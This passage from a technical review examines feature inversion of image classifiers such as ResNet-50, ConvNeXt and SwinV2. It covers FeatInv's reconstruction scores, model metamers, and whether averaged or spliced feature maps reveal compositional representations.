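Each layer of each network needs its own ControlNet. Krey and colleagues have since used FeatInv at several depths of ConvNeXt, SwinV2 and the encoder DINOv3. They normalised the feature vectors in the earlier layers, but doing so in the deepest layer made the reconstructions significantly worse, probably because the size of the vectors there carries information that their direction does not.

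### How good the reconstructions are

Neukirch and colleagues passed each reconstruction back through the network and compared the results with those for the original image. They computed the cosine similarity between the two feature vectors at each position and reported the median. They also checked whether the network's top label for the original was its top label for the reconstruction, or at least among its top five. Another score, FID, measures how much the reconstructions as a group differ statistically from real photographs, so lower is better.

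| Network | FeatInv receives | Cosine similarity | Top-5 agreement | Top-1 agreement | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Feature map | 0.40 | 87% | 63% | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt | Feature map | 0.61 | 94% | 76% | 7.1 |
| SwinV2 | Feature map | 0.57 | 95% | 81% | 11.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Pooled vector | 0.09 | 47% | 22% | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt | Pooled vector | 0.18 | 42% | 18% | 31.0 |
| SwinV2 | Pooled vector | 0.14 | 47% | 23% | 36.2 |

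These figures come from the May 2025 preprint. Neukirch and colleagues extended the paper considerably for *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which published it later that year, so the figures in the published version may differ.

The high top-5 agreement comes from an easy test. Neukirch and colleagues also ran MiniSD without any features, using prompts that named the class and its broader category. ResNet-50 put the named class among its top five for 89% of those pictures, slightly above the 87% for reconstructions from its feature map. The corresponding figures were 92% for ConvNeXt and 93% for SwinV2. A picture therefore needs little more than the right class to score this well, so the agreement is almost no evidence that the reconstructions preserve the background, the colours or the arrangement of parts.

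Cosine similarity is a stricter measure, and by it the reconstructions are far from exact preimages. A cosine of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 52 degrees and 0.40 to about 66 degrees. Neukirch and colleagues describe the alignment for the two newer networks as very good, which seems generous. The figure for ResNet-50 is even weaker than it looks, because unrelated pictures also tend to have a cosine above zero in that network's feature space.

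Other networks can also classify the reconstructed images. When ResNet-50 classified images reconstructed from ConvNeXt's features, the top-5 agreement was 92%, higher than for images reconstructed from ResNet-50's own features. A pattern that only ConvNeXt responded to could not have produced that result.

The reconstructions from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 look very similar to the originals, including their colours and fine details. Those from ResNet-50 usually show the right kind of object in the right place, but with less accurate colours and textures. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this mainly to the feature spaces and see a qualitative difference between old and new architectures. Their results suggest that training also explains much of this difference. A ResNet-50 with a newer training recipe reached a cosine of 0.50, about halfway between the original ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt. The ConvNeXt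 and SwinV2 models had also trained on a larger version of ImageNet first, and their larger input images give them finer feature maps.

### Why the spatial grid matters

Many questions about how parts form a whole also involve location, such as whether an object's features depend on its neighbours. With a feature map, one can change the vectors at a few positions, invert the result and see whether the image changes only there. This test isn't possible with a pooled vector because it has no separate positions.

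The pooled scores in the table are a poor measure of how much information averaging destroys. ResNet-50 computes its class scores from the pooled vector alone, so any true preimage of that vector would get the same scores as the original, and the agreement would be 100%. The drop to 47% must come from the way FeatInv handles pooled vectors. It copies the vector to every position of the grid, although ControlNets are meant for inputs that specify what belongs where. The cosine similarity also understates how well pooled inversion works, because it compares the pictures position by position, so a perfect preimage with the bird on the other side would score badly.

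*Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison, using an encoder that represents each ImageNet picture as 256 feature vectors. It tests how well a decoder can rebuild the picture from all 256 vectors, and from the 16 left after each block of 4 × 4 positions is pooled into one. With all 256, the reconstructions had a PSNR of 22.7 decibels, a measure of pixel accuracy where higher is better. Pooling by plain averaging reduced this to 16.6, or roughly four times the squared error, while a trained pooling step reached 21.5. So 16 vectors can hold most of the visible detail, and the damage comes mainly from plain averaging, which ResNet-50 also uses.

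Neukirch and colleagues also tried replacing the upsampling step with an attention layer that has no built-in link between feature vectors and parts of the picture. They tested it on SwinV2 because a transformer seemed most likely to benefit. The cosine similarity fell from 0.57 to 0.37 and the top-5 agreement from 95% to 79%. Apparently SwinV2's vectors still mostly describe the area around their own positions, although the attention layer may just have been harder to train.

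The upsampling step builds in the assumption that the content of a feature vector belongs at that vector's position, which makes compositionality harder to test. If someone edits one corner of a feature map and only that corner of the picture changes, the result may be partly due to FeatInv rather than the classifier.

### Working back through the network

The decoders of Dosovitskiy and Brox had to undo all the layers at once. In *Inverting Transformer-based Vision Models*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) instead trained separate inverses for sections of the network and chained them together to get back to the pixels. This is much more efficient than training a full decoder for every layer, because the inverse of an early section can be reused for all the later ones. They applied the method to ViT and to the Detection Transformer, which locates objects in a picture. Like the older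 decoders, each inverse gives only one output for each input, so it can't show the range of pictures that fit the features. Errors from one section also carry over into the next.

Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, also works back through the network, but to find what a selected feature corresponds to in the computation that produced it. Inversion normally starts from the features alone and looks for images that would produce them. Shu points out that searches from different random starts can find images that match the features about equally well but look little like the image the features came from. He therefore uses that source image as well as the features.

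The method first runs the network on the source picture and records all the activations. It then starts from the selected feature, which can be a whole layer, one channel or one position, and goes back one stage at a time. Backpropagation supplies a signal at each stage, but this signal does not estimate the earlier activation. For example, if a stage multiplies its input by 3, an input of 2 becomes 6. Inverting the stage divides 6 by 3 and recovers the 2, but backpropagation multiplies 6 by 3 and gives 18.

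In this example, dividing the signal by 9 would repair it. Real stages have many channels, so Shu uses a matrix,

G = S_HR (S_RR + λI)⁻¹.

S_RR holds the average products of the backpropagated signals with each other, and S_HR holds the average products of the true activations with those signals, both measured on a set of calibration images. The formula is ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear prediction, and the small constant λ keeps it stable. The method then passes the estimate forward through a linear approximation of the stage and compares the result with the original activation. A second matrix turns the mismatch into a correction. The same two matrices work for new pictures and new choices of feature, so the method doesn't need to run a search each time. They also have no constant term, so a feature of zero gives a blank result and the method can't add a standard picture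 that doesn't depend on the feature.

The source picture does influence the result in another way, because it determines which ReLUs are active and where attention goes, and the backward pass depends on both. When Shu combined a feature with the recorded computation of a different picture, the inverse changed to follow that computation. He regards this as a strength, since the aim is to explain the feature as it arose in one particular picture, but it makes the contents of the feature itself hard to determine. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that in one late layer of AlexNet, the pattern of active and inactive channels held nearly all the recoverable information about the image. If similar patterns from earlier layers guide the inversion, a beak may appear in the result even though the selected feature no longer contains information about one.

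Shu therefore doesn't judge an inverse by whether the network maps it back to the target features. He tests whether a group of features matters for the label by changing those features inside the network and measuring the effect on the prediction. Mixed features pose a further problem because the average of a dog's features and a boat's features has no source picture. One would have to choose which picture's computation to follow, and the choice would affect what appears in the image.

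## When does an inverted image tell us about the classifier?

An inverted image depends on the classifier's features and on the image prior, and a very small example is enough to separate the two. Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂, and the encoder adds them up:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂.

Inverting the target 3 means finding two brightness values that add up to 3. The images (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) all qualify. With a prior that favours a few bright pixels on a dark background, inversion returns (3, 0) or (0, 3). With one that favours smooth images, it returns (1.5, 1.5). Each image gives 3 when passed back through the encoder, so a re-encoding check can't distinguish them.

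Suppose we use this encoder to test how parts combine. One picture is bright on the left, (4, 0), and another is bright on the right, (0, 2). Their features are 4 and 2, which average to 3. Inverting this average with the smoothness prior gives light on both sides, as if the features had kept both parts. Inverting it with the other prior gives a single bright pixel, as if one part had displaced the other. Neither result is evidence about the encoder, which keeps only the total brightness and doesn't record which side is bright.

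Real image generators are far less constrained than this, so a good one can produce a coherent scene from incoherent features. Features that combine perfectly can also come out as a blur if the generator is poor.

### Three ways an inversion can mislead

In the two-pixel encoder, many different inputs produce the same output. When this happens in a real network, the prior fills in what the features leave open, which can make the features look compositional even if they are not. If the features specify only a bird, the prior will add branches and sky, because these often appear together in natural images, and the result looks like a scene built from three parts. The prior can also hide compositionality. If the features of a boat on a lawn specify the lawn only loosely, the prior may put the boat on water.

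Edited features can have the opposite problem and match no natural image. Brightness can't be negative, so no two-pixel image adds up to −1, and a search for one ends at (0, 0), whose feature is 0. Adding, averaging or scaling a real network's features may also produce a vector that no photograph has. A generator trained on photographs will still produce a photograph-like image, and if that image happens to show the intended combination, the edit looks successful. A failed edit doesn't refute compositionality either. In a perfectly additive space, averaging the features of a red object and a blue one averages u(red) and u(blue), and the result need not be the vector of any colour.

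Finally, the features may have a natural preimage that the decoder can't find because the features lie outside its training range. Suppose a decoder has learned only from two-pixel images that add up to at most 4. The target 5 has preimages, such as (2.5, 2.5), but the decoder may return an image that adds up to 4. A decoder outside its training range can make an incoherent mixture look coherent by returning a familiar scene, or make sound features look broken by producing distortions. Neukirch and colleagues found that weakening a concept's features worked better than strengthening them, and they suspect this is because the strengthened vectors were larger than any in FeatInv's training data.

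Researchers who reconstruct images from brain activity have run into the same difficulty. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) describes "output dimension collapse", in which a regression model trained on clustered examples produces only outputs in a subspace of its training set. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) discusses methods that are trained on brain activity from people looking at pictures and then used to reconstruct what people imagine. Good results on seen pictures don't guarantee good results on imagined ones, where plausible but spurious reconstructions are most likely. Inverting edited features is similar, since the decoder was trained only on unedited ones.

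A poor re-encoding score can mean either that the features are impossible or that the decoder is out of its range. A direct search over pixels can sometimes settle which. If the search finds a natural-looking image with the target features, the problem was the decoder. Otherwise the question stays open, because the search may have got stuck.

### Matching features, unrecognisable images

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated preimages without an image prior. They started from white noise and adjusted the pixels until the activations at a chosen stage of a network matched those for a photograph. They call these images model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. They accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's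 far better than the activations of random pairs of training images match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph.

About twenty people per experiment then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard object-recognition networks, people recognised fewer metamers from later stages, and at the latest stages they did little better than chance. The networks still classified these images as accurately as the originals. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, although their activations typically had a correlation close to 1 with the target's. The results were much the same for networks trained without labels.

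So when inverting a late layer gives a natural-looking image, the prior has selected it from a set of preimages that also contains noise. Feather and colleagues avoided priors for this reason. When they generated AlexNet metamers with a smoothness penalty, people recognised more of them, but still far fewer than natural images. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) extended the test to more networks, including a vision transformer. Late-layer metamers of single networks were again unrecognisable, but metamers that matched several networks at once were easier to recognise.

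The same thing happens at a network's output. In the two-pixel encoder, adding (1, −1) to any image leaves the sum unchanged. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) work backwards through simple networks and add random vectors of this kind at every layer. For transformers, they instead start from a random image and solve for one that produces the desired output. In tests on networks trained on handwritten digits, they found noise-like images that even a fine-tuned DINOv3 with 99.8% accuracy assigned to a chosen digit with at least 90% probability.

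Ignoring inverted images that don't look like photographs is reasonable when the features come from real pictures. A classifier only has to distinguish photographs, so it makes sense to ask what its features mean among photographs. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, restrict their inversions to images that are likely under the training data. The case for this restriction is much weaker when the features have been edited, because it then produces a natural image even if no natural image matches the features.

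### Different features, the same image

Different features can also invert to the same image. Suppose an encoder stores an image's single brightness value x twice, so that f(x) = (x, x). If we edit the features of an image with x = 3 from (3, 3) to (4, 2), the image with the closest features is still x = 3, so the inverted image doesn't change.

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, found a large effect of this kind. They added random noise to the features of photographs and then searched for images that matched the noisy features. In the lower layers of VGG19, the correlation between the original and noisy features could fall to about 0.3, and the recovered images still had a pixel correlation of at least 0.9 with the original photographs. Lower layers of the encoders DINOv2 and CLIP behaved similarly.

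The search used a mild prior that favours images without high-frequency artefacts, so Onoo and colleagues repeated the experiment without it and got similar results. In another control, they removed the network and added the noise directly to the pixels. The images tolerated much less noise this way than in VGG19's middle layers, so the prior alone can't explain the recovery. The researchers attribute the recovery mainly to redundancy in the middle layers, which have many more numbers than are needed to specify a natural image.

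An unchanged picture therefore doesn't prove that an edit barely changed the features, because the inversion may have discarded the edit, as with (4, 2). A low re-encoding score also doesn't prove that the picture is wrong, because the right picture can have features far from a noisy target. But random noise is a special case. A meaningful edit may well be more like one from (3, 3) to (4, 4), which would change the picture. The effect was also weaker in higher layers, so it may matter less for the final feature maps that FeatInv inverts.

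### Reaching the features by an unusual route

A classifier may process an inverted image differently from a photograph in its earlier layers, even when the image has the right final features. The best evidence comes from feature visualisation, a related method that searches for an image that strongly activates one channel instead of matching a whole set of features. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks to fool this method and showed how badly it can go wrong.

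Researchers inserted a small circuit into Inception-V1 with a detector that distinguished photographs from synthetic visualisations 99.49% of the time. With this circuit, a channel could respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a doughnut. Altering every visualisation in the last layer this way reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50, they added filters that were inactive on natural images but active during visualisation. These filters made the visualisations of all 512 channels in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

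Inversion experiments don't normally involve sabotaged networks, but Geirhos and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in the ordinary Inception-V1. Throughout the first two thirds of its layers, the visualisation of a class and photographs of the same class produced activations roughly as dissimilar as those for photographs of different classes. The activations became more similar only in the last third.

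Inversion is open to the same objection. Matching a late layer doesn't directly constrain the earlier ones, and the metamers of Feather and colleagues did differ from their photographs in earlier layers. An inverted image of a bird might produce the right final features without activating the earlier channels that respond to feathers in photographs. It would then reveal little about how the network builds up its representation of a bird. One can compare the earlier layers too, but Geirhos and colleagues stress that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient for a method to be trustworthy. They also prove that knowing which images activate a channel most and least generally isn't enough to predict its response to other images. That theorem applies to visualisation by maximisation and doesn't rule out reliable inversion.

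### What a convincing picture is worth

A convincing picture is good evidence only if the method would rarely produce one without the relevant information. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express this as a likelihood ratio:

Λ = Pr(convincing | information present) / Pr(convincing | information absent).

Suppose a picture looks realistic 95% of the time when the features contain the information and 90% of the time when they don't. The likelihood ratio Λ is then only about 1.06, so realism is almost no evidence that the features contain the information. Now suppose the test is to pick the true source image out of 100 candidates. If a genuine reconstruction succeeds 90% of the time and a spurious one succeeds 1% of the time, Λ is 90. These numbers are illustrative, but *BrainBits* (2024) measured how well generators do at brain reconstruction without information from the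 brain, and found that this random baseline was far higher than most people would expect.

This matters especially for claims about parts. Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that once the category is fixed, a generative prior tends to determine colour, shape and context together. If an inversion of indigo bunting features shows blue plumage, a short beak and a branch, the generator could have supplied all three from "indigo bunting", so they don't count as three independent successes. Recovering a white bunting on a red sofa would be much better evidence, because the generator is unlikely to produce that combination on its own.

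A reconstruction can also contain plausible details that are wrong. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes these errors from visible artefacts and detects them by comparing the reconstruction with the original. Mixed or edited features usually have no original picture, so most tests of compositionality can't use this comparison.

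### The checks and what they rule out

Re-encoding an inverted image can confirm that it has the target features. The cosine similarity between the re-encoded and target features is meaningful only relative to the scores for unedited features and for pairs of unrelated photographs. For ConvNeXt, FeatInv's median cosine on unedited features is 0.61, so an edited map that scores about the same is no harder to invert than an ordinary one. A much lower score may mean that the features are impossible or outside the decoder's range. Neukirch and colleagues call for a way to detect such feature maps.

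Re-encoding can't show that the picture resembles anything. In an example that Kamitani and Shirakawa discuss, researchers reconstructed images from CLIP features decoded from brain activity. Comparing features in the same CLIP space picked the true image over an alternative about 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. Pixel correlation was close to chance.

Many images can produce the same features, and inverting those features with several random seeds shows some of these images. According to Rombach and colleagues, whatever stays constant across the samples is in the features, and whatever varies is information that the network discarded. The claim about variation is sound as long as all the samples match the target features equally well. The claim about constancy is less safe, because a generator that nearly always puts boats on water may do so in every sample even if the features don't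 encode water. A second set of samples, generated from the class name without any features, would show which details stay constant anyway.

To test whether the classifier's learning matters, one can replace its learned weights with random ones, train a new decoder and repeat the experiment. Shu cites earlier work in which some methods for highlighting important pixels gave similar results after researchers had randomised the model. For inversion, the comparison should focus on edited or mixed features, because random filters can preserve much of a picture and may therefore allow a good reconstruction of an unedited photograph. If mixtures looked just as coherent with random weights, the coherence would come from the architecture and the generator.

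Krey and colleagues used random edits of equal size as a control, to rule out that any edit of that size would have the same effect. If a "sky" edit changes the sky and random edits don't, the effect depends on the edit's direction. But random edits may also move the features further from those of natural images, and the decoder may handle them worse for that reason alone.

### Judging the image with a different classifier

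Classifying the image with a different network guards against patterns that only the original network responds to. Neukirch and colleagues reconstructed images from the features of three networks and classified the results with all three. The table gives the agreement between predictions for the original images and the reconstructions (top-5 / top-1).

| Judge | Images from ResNet-50 features | Images from ConvNeXt features | Images from SwinV2 features |
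|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87% / 63% | 92% / 72% | 94% / 77% |
| ConvNeXt | 85% / 60% | 94% / 76% | 95% / 79% |
| SwinV2 | 87% / 65% | 95% / 80% | 95% / 81% |

The source of the features matters more than which network classifies the image, so the class is recognisable to networks in general. By contrast, other networks generally failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of ResNet-50. Much of this difference probably comes from the prior, because FeatInv's generator produces natural images, which all three networks have learned to classify.

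On images made from the class name alone, the three judges had top-1 accuracies of 68%, 71% and 72%. Images made from ResNet-50's features score lower than this with every judge, while those from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 score higher. The ConvNeXt and SwinV2 features thus seem to contribute something beyond a typical picture of the class. However, the comparison isn't exact, because the right answer is the named class for images made from the name and the prediction for the original photograph for images made from features.

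None of this shows that features combine additively. All the images in the table come from unedited features, so they test only whether a decoder can recover recognisable content from those features. For example, the four coloured shapes have different features, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (3, 3), so a decoder could learn to return the right picture for each, and every other classifier would agree with the result. The features would still fail the additivity test, with an interaction of (2, 2).

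The same problem can arise after an edit. For this network, adding the colour and shape steps gives (1, 1) instead of the red square's (3, 3). A generator might still produce a perfect red square from (1, 1), and a second classifier would classify it as one. Only re-encoding the image through the original network would reveal the mismatch.

### FeatInv on artwork

To test FeatInv on less familiar images, Neukirch and colleagues gave it ConvNeXt features of artworks from the BAID dataset. They describe these artworks as slightly outside the scope of the ImageNet models. In randomly selected examples, the reconstructions still captured the content well, but their style differed from the originals more than it did for ImageNet photographs. Neukirch and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust.

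The result is encouraging for unfamiliar inputs, but it is a judgement by eye on a small selection of examples. It also can't show whether ConvNeXt discarded the style or FeatInv failed to reproduce it. More importantly, success on paintings is only weak evidence that FeatInv can be trusted on mixtures. Every artwork's features come from a real image, so a preimage certainly exists, but an average of two feature maps may not have one.

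## What appears when the features of two images are mixed?

The simplest way to mix two images A and B in feature space is to take a weighted average of their features,

φ_mix = λφ_A + (1 − λ)φ_B,

where λ is the share of A. One then inverts φ_mix, passes the resulting image back through the network, and compares its features with φ_mix. With λ = 1 this is an ordinary inversion of A, and with λ = 0 an ordinary inversion of B. For any value in between, the target doesn't come from a photograph, and there may be no image that has it.

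For feature maps, the formula applies at each position separately, so the top left vector of the mixture is the average of the two top left vectors. Splicing instead takes the vectors in one region from A and all the others from B, without changing any of them. This tests locality, meaning whether the content of a vector stays at that vector's position. Averaging puts the content of two pictures into the same vector, so it bears more directly on how concepts combine.

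### FeatInv on averaged and spliced maps

Neukirch and colleagues tried both operations on ConvNeXt. For averaging, they combined the feature maps of pairs of photographs at several weights, inverted each weighted map into an image, and re-encoded that image. The cosine similarity between the weighted map and the re-encoded one was highest for the unmixed maps and typically lowest at equal weights. They think this suggests that averaging feature maps is not well defined in general. But the foreground object of one photograph and the background of the other, such as a bird and a landscape, often seemed to combine reasonably. The paper gives example pictures of this but no averages over a test set, so it doesn't show how often such combinations succeed.

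Replacing a region of the feature map had a very local effect on the reconstruction. Neukirch and colleagues note that this fits the way FeatInv simply enlarges the feature map to the size of the picture. Some of the locality may therefore come from that step rather than from ConvNeXt. The result still isn't trivial, since each ConvNeXt vector depends on much more of the picture than its own patch, so the vectors along the seam depend on neighbours that the splice has removed. One could check how much this matters without inversion, by cutting and pasting the same regions in the original photographs, encoding the collage, and comparing its feature map with the spliced one.

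### Why the similarity falls at equal weights

A short calculation shows how much similarity to expect. Let a and b be feature vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c, and let m = (a + b)/2 be their average. Then

‖m‖² = (1 + 1 + 2c)/4 = (1 + c)/2,

so m has length √((1 + c)/2). The dot product of m and a is also (1 + c)/2. Dividing it by the length of m gives their cosine, which is again √((1 + c)/2), and the same holds for b. If c = 0.2, the average has length 0.77 and a cosine of 0.77 with each source.

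An inverter that ignored B and returned A exactly would therefore score 0.77, well above FeatInv's median of 0.61 for unmixed ConvNeXt maps. The comparison is fairer if the inverter is only as accurate as FeatInv usually is. If the features of its picture of A have a cosine of 0.61 with a, and its errors are unrelated to a and b, their cosine with the average is 0.61 × 0.77, or about 0.47. The table extends the calculation to other weights, still with c = 0.2.

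| Share of A in the mixture | Score for returning A exactly | Score for returning A with FeatInv's usual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 75% | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.47 |

An inverter that always returned the picture with the larger share of the mix would, by symmetry, score highest at both ends and lowest in the middle. Neukirch and colleagues found this same pattern, so it doesn't by itself show that the average is ill-defined.

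Combinations that look sensible have the same problem. Suppose the inverter is given averaged features but produces a splice, which follows A wherever the bird is and B everywhere else. The splice's features then match only one source at each position, so at equal weights it also scores 0.77 everywhere, or 0.47 with FeatInv's accuracy.

The similarity curve should therefore come with c for each pair of photographs and the score that the better-matching source would get. Reporting the reconstruction's similarity to A and to B separately would also help. With c = 0.2, an exact preimage of the equal mixture has a cosine of 0.77 with both, while a copy of A has a cosine of 1 with A and 0.2 with B. Measuring these similarities at each position would also reveal the bird-shaped splice.

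The average is 23% shorter than its sources, so another baseline should control for length. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, but a generator's output might. In *Understanding invariance via feedforward inversion of discriminatively trained classifiers*, Teterwak and colleagues multiplied a classifier's scores by factors from about 0.5 to 2 and inverted the results. For a robust classifier, one trained to resist misleading pixel changes, this changed almost nothing but the image's contrast and sharpness. For an ordinary classifier, it also changed the content slightly, such as the shape of a coral reef. FeatInv's curve should therefore include unmixed maps shrunk to the length of the mixture. If their similarity falls as much as that of the mixtures, the mixing isn't the cause.

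### What additivity predicts for an average

Even a similarity below all these baselines wouldn't be evidence against an additive feature space. In the additive version of the coloured shapes, the blue circle is at (0, 0), the red circle at (1, 0), the blue square at (0, 1) and the red square at (1, 1). The average of the red circle and the blue square is (0.5, 0.5), which is about 0.71 away from each of the four pictures, so none of them has these features even though the space is additive. Since the average is no closer to the red square than to the blue circle, an inverted image that shows a red square does so because of the generator, not the features.

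The bird and the landscape are a similar case. If foreground and background contribute additively, the features of a photograph of the bird in the landscape are the full bird vector plus the full landscape vector. The average has half of each, plus half of the bird's original background and half of whatever stood in front of the landscape. The features of such a photograph should therefore differ from the average. To get them in an additive space, one would start from the features of the original bird photograph and replace only the background vector.

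FeatInv's two findings, the low similarity and the plausible combinations, are thus compatible with additivity, but neither is good evidence for it. The combinations might have a simpler explanation. If the bird's original background is plain sky, its vectors may contain little that conflicts with the landscape, so the generator can draw a familiar scene from the mixed features. Pairs with two detailed backgrounds, or with a different object at the same place in each photograph, would test this explanation.

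### Double exposures and morphs

Earlier inversion methods produced other kinds of mixture. Dosovitskiy and Brox averaged the AlexNet features of two images and passed the result to their decoders. Features from the fifth convolutional layer produced a simple overlay of the two photographs. With features from the next layer, which is the first fully connected layer, one image morphed smoothly into the other.

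A double exposure can arise from the decoder in two ways. If the mixed features fit images like A and images like B about equally well, a decoder trained to return the expected preimage will overlay them, and the overlay means "A or B" rather than "A and B". Alternatively, the decoder may be close to linear for this layer. Averaging its inputs then averages its outputs:

g((φ_A + φ_B)/2) ≈ (g(φ_A) + g(φ_B))/2.

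The overlay does not show in either case that the network represents the two objects together. Re-encoding the overlay could give features quite different from the mixed ones.

A smooth morph is also weak evidence of compositionality. If a decoder's output changes gradually with its input, it will produce a smooth morph between two sets of features whatever those features mean. The halfway image between a dog and a boat may also be neither, in which case no parts have been combined. Dosovitskiy and Brox tested their decoders on random vectors. They drew each channel's value independently from the values it took across 4,096 images, which destroys the relations between channels. The images from the fifth convolutional layer looked like abstract art, but those from the fully connected layers were much more realistic. A realistic halfway image from those layers therefore doesn't show that the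 average is a meaningful point in AlexNet's feature space.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, removed the decoder and the image prior. They searched directly for an image x that minimises

‖λR(x₁) + (1 − λ)R(x₂) − R(x)‖,

where R gives the features just before the readout. With a robust ResNet-50, the images changed from one photograph to the other in a plausible way, without the ghostly outlines of a pixel blend. With an ordinary ResNet-50, they looked much like a pixel blend, which was in fact the starting point of the search.

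The failure with the ordinary network happens because the search can match the target features through changes that people hardly notice, so the visible content comes from the starting image. Engstrom and colleagues also showed that one can start from a photograph, match the features of a completely different one, and end with an image that looks almost the same as at the start. A double exposure from such a search therefore doesn't show how the network combines features.

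The success with the robust network is better evidence than a morph from a trained decoder, because no generator supplied natural-looking content. But robust training produces a different feature space. On ImageNet, the robust ResNet-50 classified 57.9% of images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary one. The interpolations also came from networks trained on only nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. They are judged by eye, and a path between two pictures can look plausible without ever combining their parts.

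Teterwak and colleagues interpolated between the class scores of two photographs and inverted the results with a generator. Every step looked natural for both a robust and an ordinary ResNet-152, and the robust network gave the smoother sequence. They trained a generator of the same design for each network, so this difference probably comes from the networks. But even with unmixed scores, the reconstructions often lost the original label. Among photographs that the network had classified correctly, the reconstruction got the same label only 54% of the time for the robust network and 49% for the ordinary one. An intermediate image can therefore look natural without producing the interpolated scores it was generated from.

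### Two objects in one picture

A scene that contains both objects looks more compositional than a morph or a double exposure, but whether it is a correct inversion depends on the layer. Pooling averages features over positions, so if the left half of a picture has the same average features as image A and the right half has the same average features as image B, the picture's pooled vector is exactly the average of A's and B's pooled vectors. A picture of the two objects side by side is therefore a natural candidate for an equal mixture of pooled vectors.

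A mixture of two images' feature maps usually isn't the feature map of a scene that contains both objects. If image A has a bird in the centre and image B has a dog there, the central vector of the mixture is half bird and half dog. A scene with the bird on the left and the dog on the right has a different map. If FeatInv produced such a scene from the mixture, the generator would have rearranged the content, and the scene's re-encoded map should match the mixed map poorly.

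Methods designed for blending images avoid averaging features position by position. *Vibe Spaces for Creatively Connecting and Expressing Visual Concepts* (2025) starts from the encoder DINO and learns a compact space for each pair of images, typically with about six numbers per patch. The method matches attributes of the two images, then follows a path through the learned space and generates images along it. Good blends made this way are evidence about the learned space, but they don't show that averaging DINO's own features would work.

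Even for pooled vectors, the equal average is right only if the network responds to two objects with the average of its responses to each. Neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, tend to respond this way, so researchers have tested whether a network does too. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) reports a test of AlexNet with one object above the centre of a grey background and another below it. In the second-last layer, the responses to pairs varied more than those of the neurons and were typically greater than the average of the responses to each object alone. An equal mixture would therefore tend to be too weak for a scene that shows both objects at their original size.

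The result may differ between networks. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* describes a similar experiment on VGG-16 with two or three objects, restricted to channels that responded at all three locations. The higher layers showed averaging, but according to *Multiple visual objects are represented differently in the human brain*, this conclusion rests on a mean over all the channels, and individual channels may behave quite differently. For a given classifier, one can test whether the mixture corresponds to a two-object scene, without a generator, by encoding a real picture of both objects and comparing its features with the mixture.

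### Impossible mixtures and weak decoders

When a mixture inverts badly, there may be no natural image with those features, or the decoder may have failed to find one. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to tell these apart. It uses an existing diffusion model without training it on any features, so a mixture can't fall outside the range of training features, as it could with FeatInv. Each denoising step estimates the finished image, passes it through the network, and is adjusted to reduce the squared distance between the estimate's features and the target.

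They tested it on the pooled ResNet-50 features of 200 photographs. The mean squared distance to the target was 8.6, compared with 277 for the trained diffusion decoder of Bordes and colleagues. On average, the nearest other photograph in the dataset was 70.7 away, closer than the trained decoder's output. A poor score from a trained decoder therefore doesn't show that the target is impossible. The drawback is that it takes about two and a half hours per image.

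Shirahama and colleagues also tried target features that probably no natural image produces. CLIP maps captions and pictures into the same feature space, but to different regions. When the target was a caption's features, the features of the generated images stayed at a mean squared distance of 66.3 from it, compared with about 0.08 when the target came from a photograph. Much of this gap arose because the caption vectors were about five times as long as those of pictures. Shrinking them to the typical length of picture features reduced the distance to 2.5, still about thirty times the distance for photographs. As a control, the researchers multiplied the features of photographs by 0.8 and 1.2. The method matched these targets with a cosine similarity above 0.99 and produced images with the right main content. The researchers conclude that there are no real images near the caption features.

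The same comparison would work for mixtures, with the method run on the features of photographs, on the same features shrunk to the length of the mixture, and on the mixture itself. If the method fails only on the mixture, probably no natural image has those features. If it succeeds on the mixture and the image is recognisable, the decoder caused FeatInv's low similarity. A small feature distance alone wouldn't show this, because human judges could not recognise the main objects in 17% of the ResNet-50 images, even though the features matched closely.

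Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, avoided the decoder problem altogether by building a classifier that can run backwards. Each block splits its numbers into two halves, x and y, and computes

(x, y) → (y, x + F(y)).

Since y is unchanged, one can compute F(y) again and subtract it to recover x. In one version of the network, the features before pooling have as many numbers as the image, and each feature vector comes from exactly one image. This version's error rate on ImageNet was 26.7%, compared with 24.7% for a ResNet-50.

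When Jacobsen and colleagues averaged the features of two pictures and ran the network backwards, the intermediate images were noisy but mostly still recognisable. Some changes, such as turning a face, seemed to follow a straight line in feature space, but Engstrom and colleagues say the result isn't a semantic interpolation. The noise can't have come from a generator, because the method didn't use one. In this network, the average of the feature maps of two natural images generally isn't the feature map of a clean photograph.

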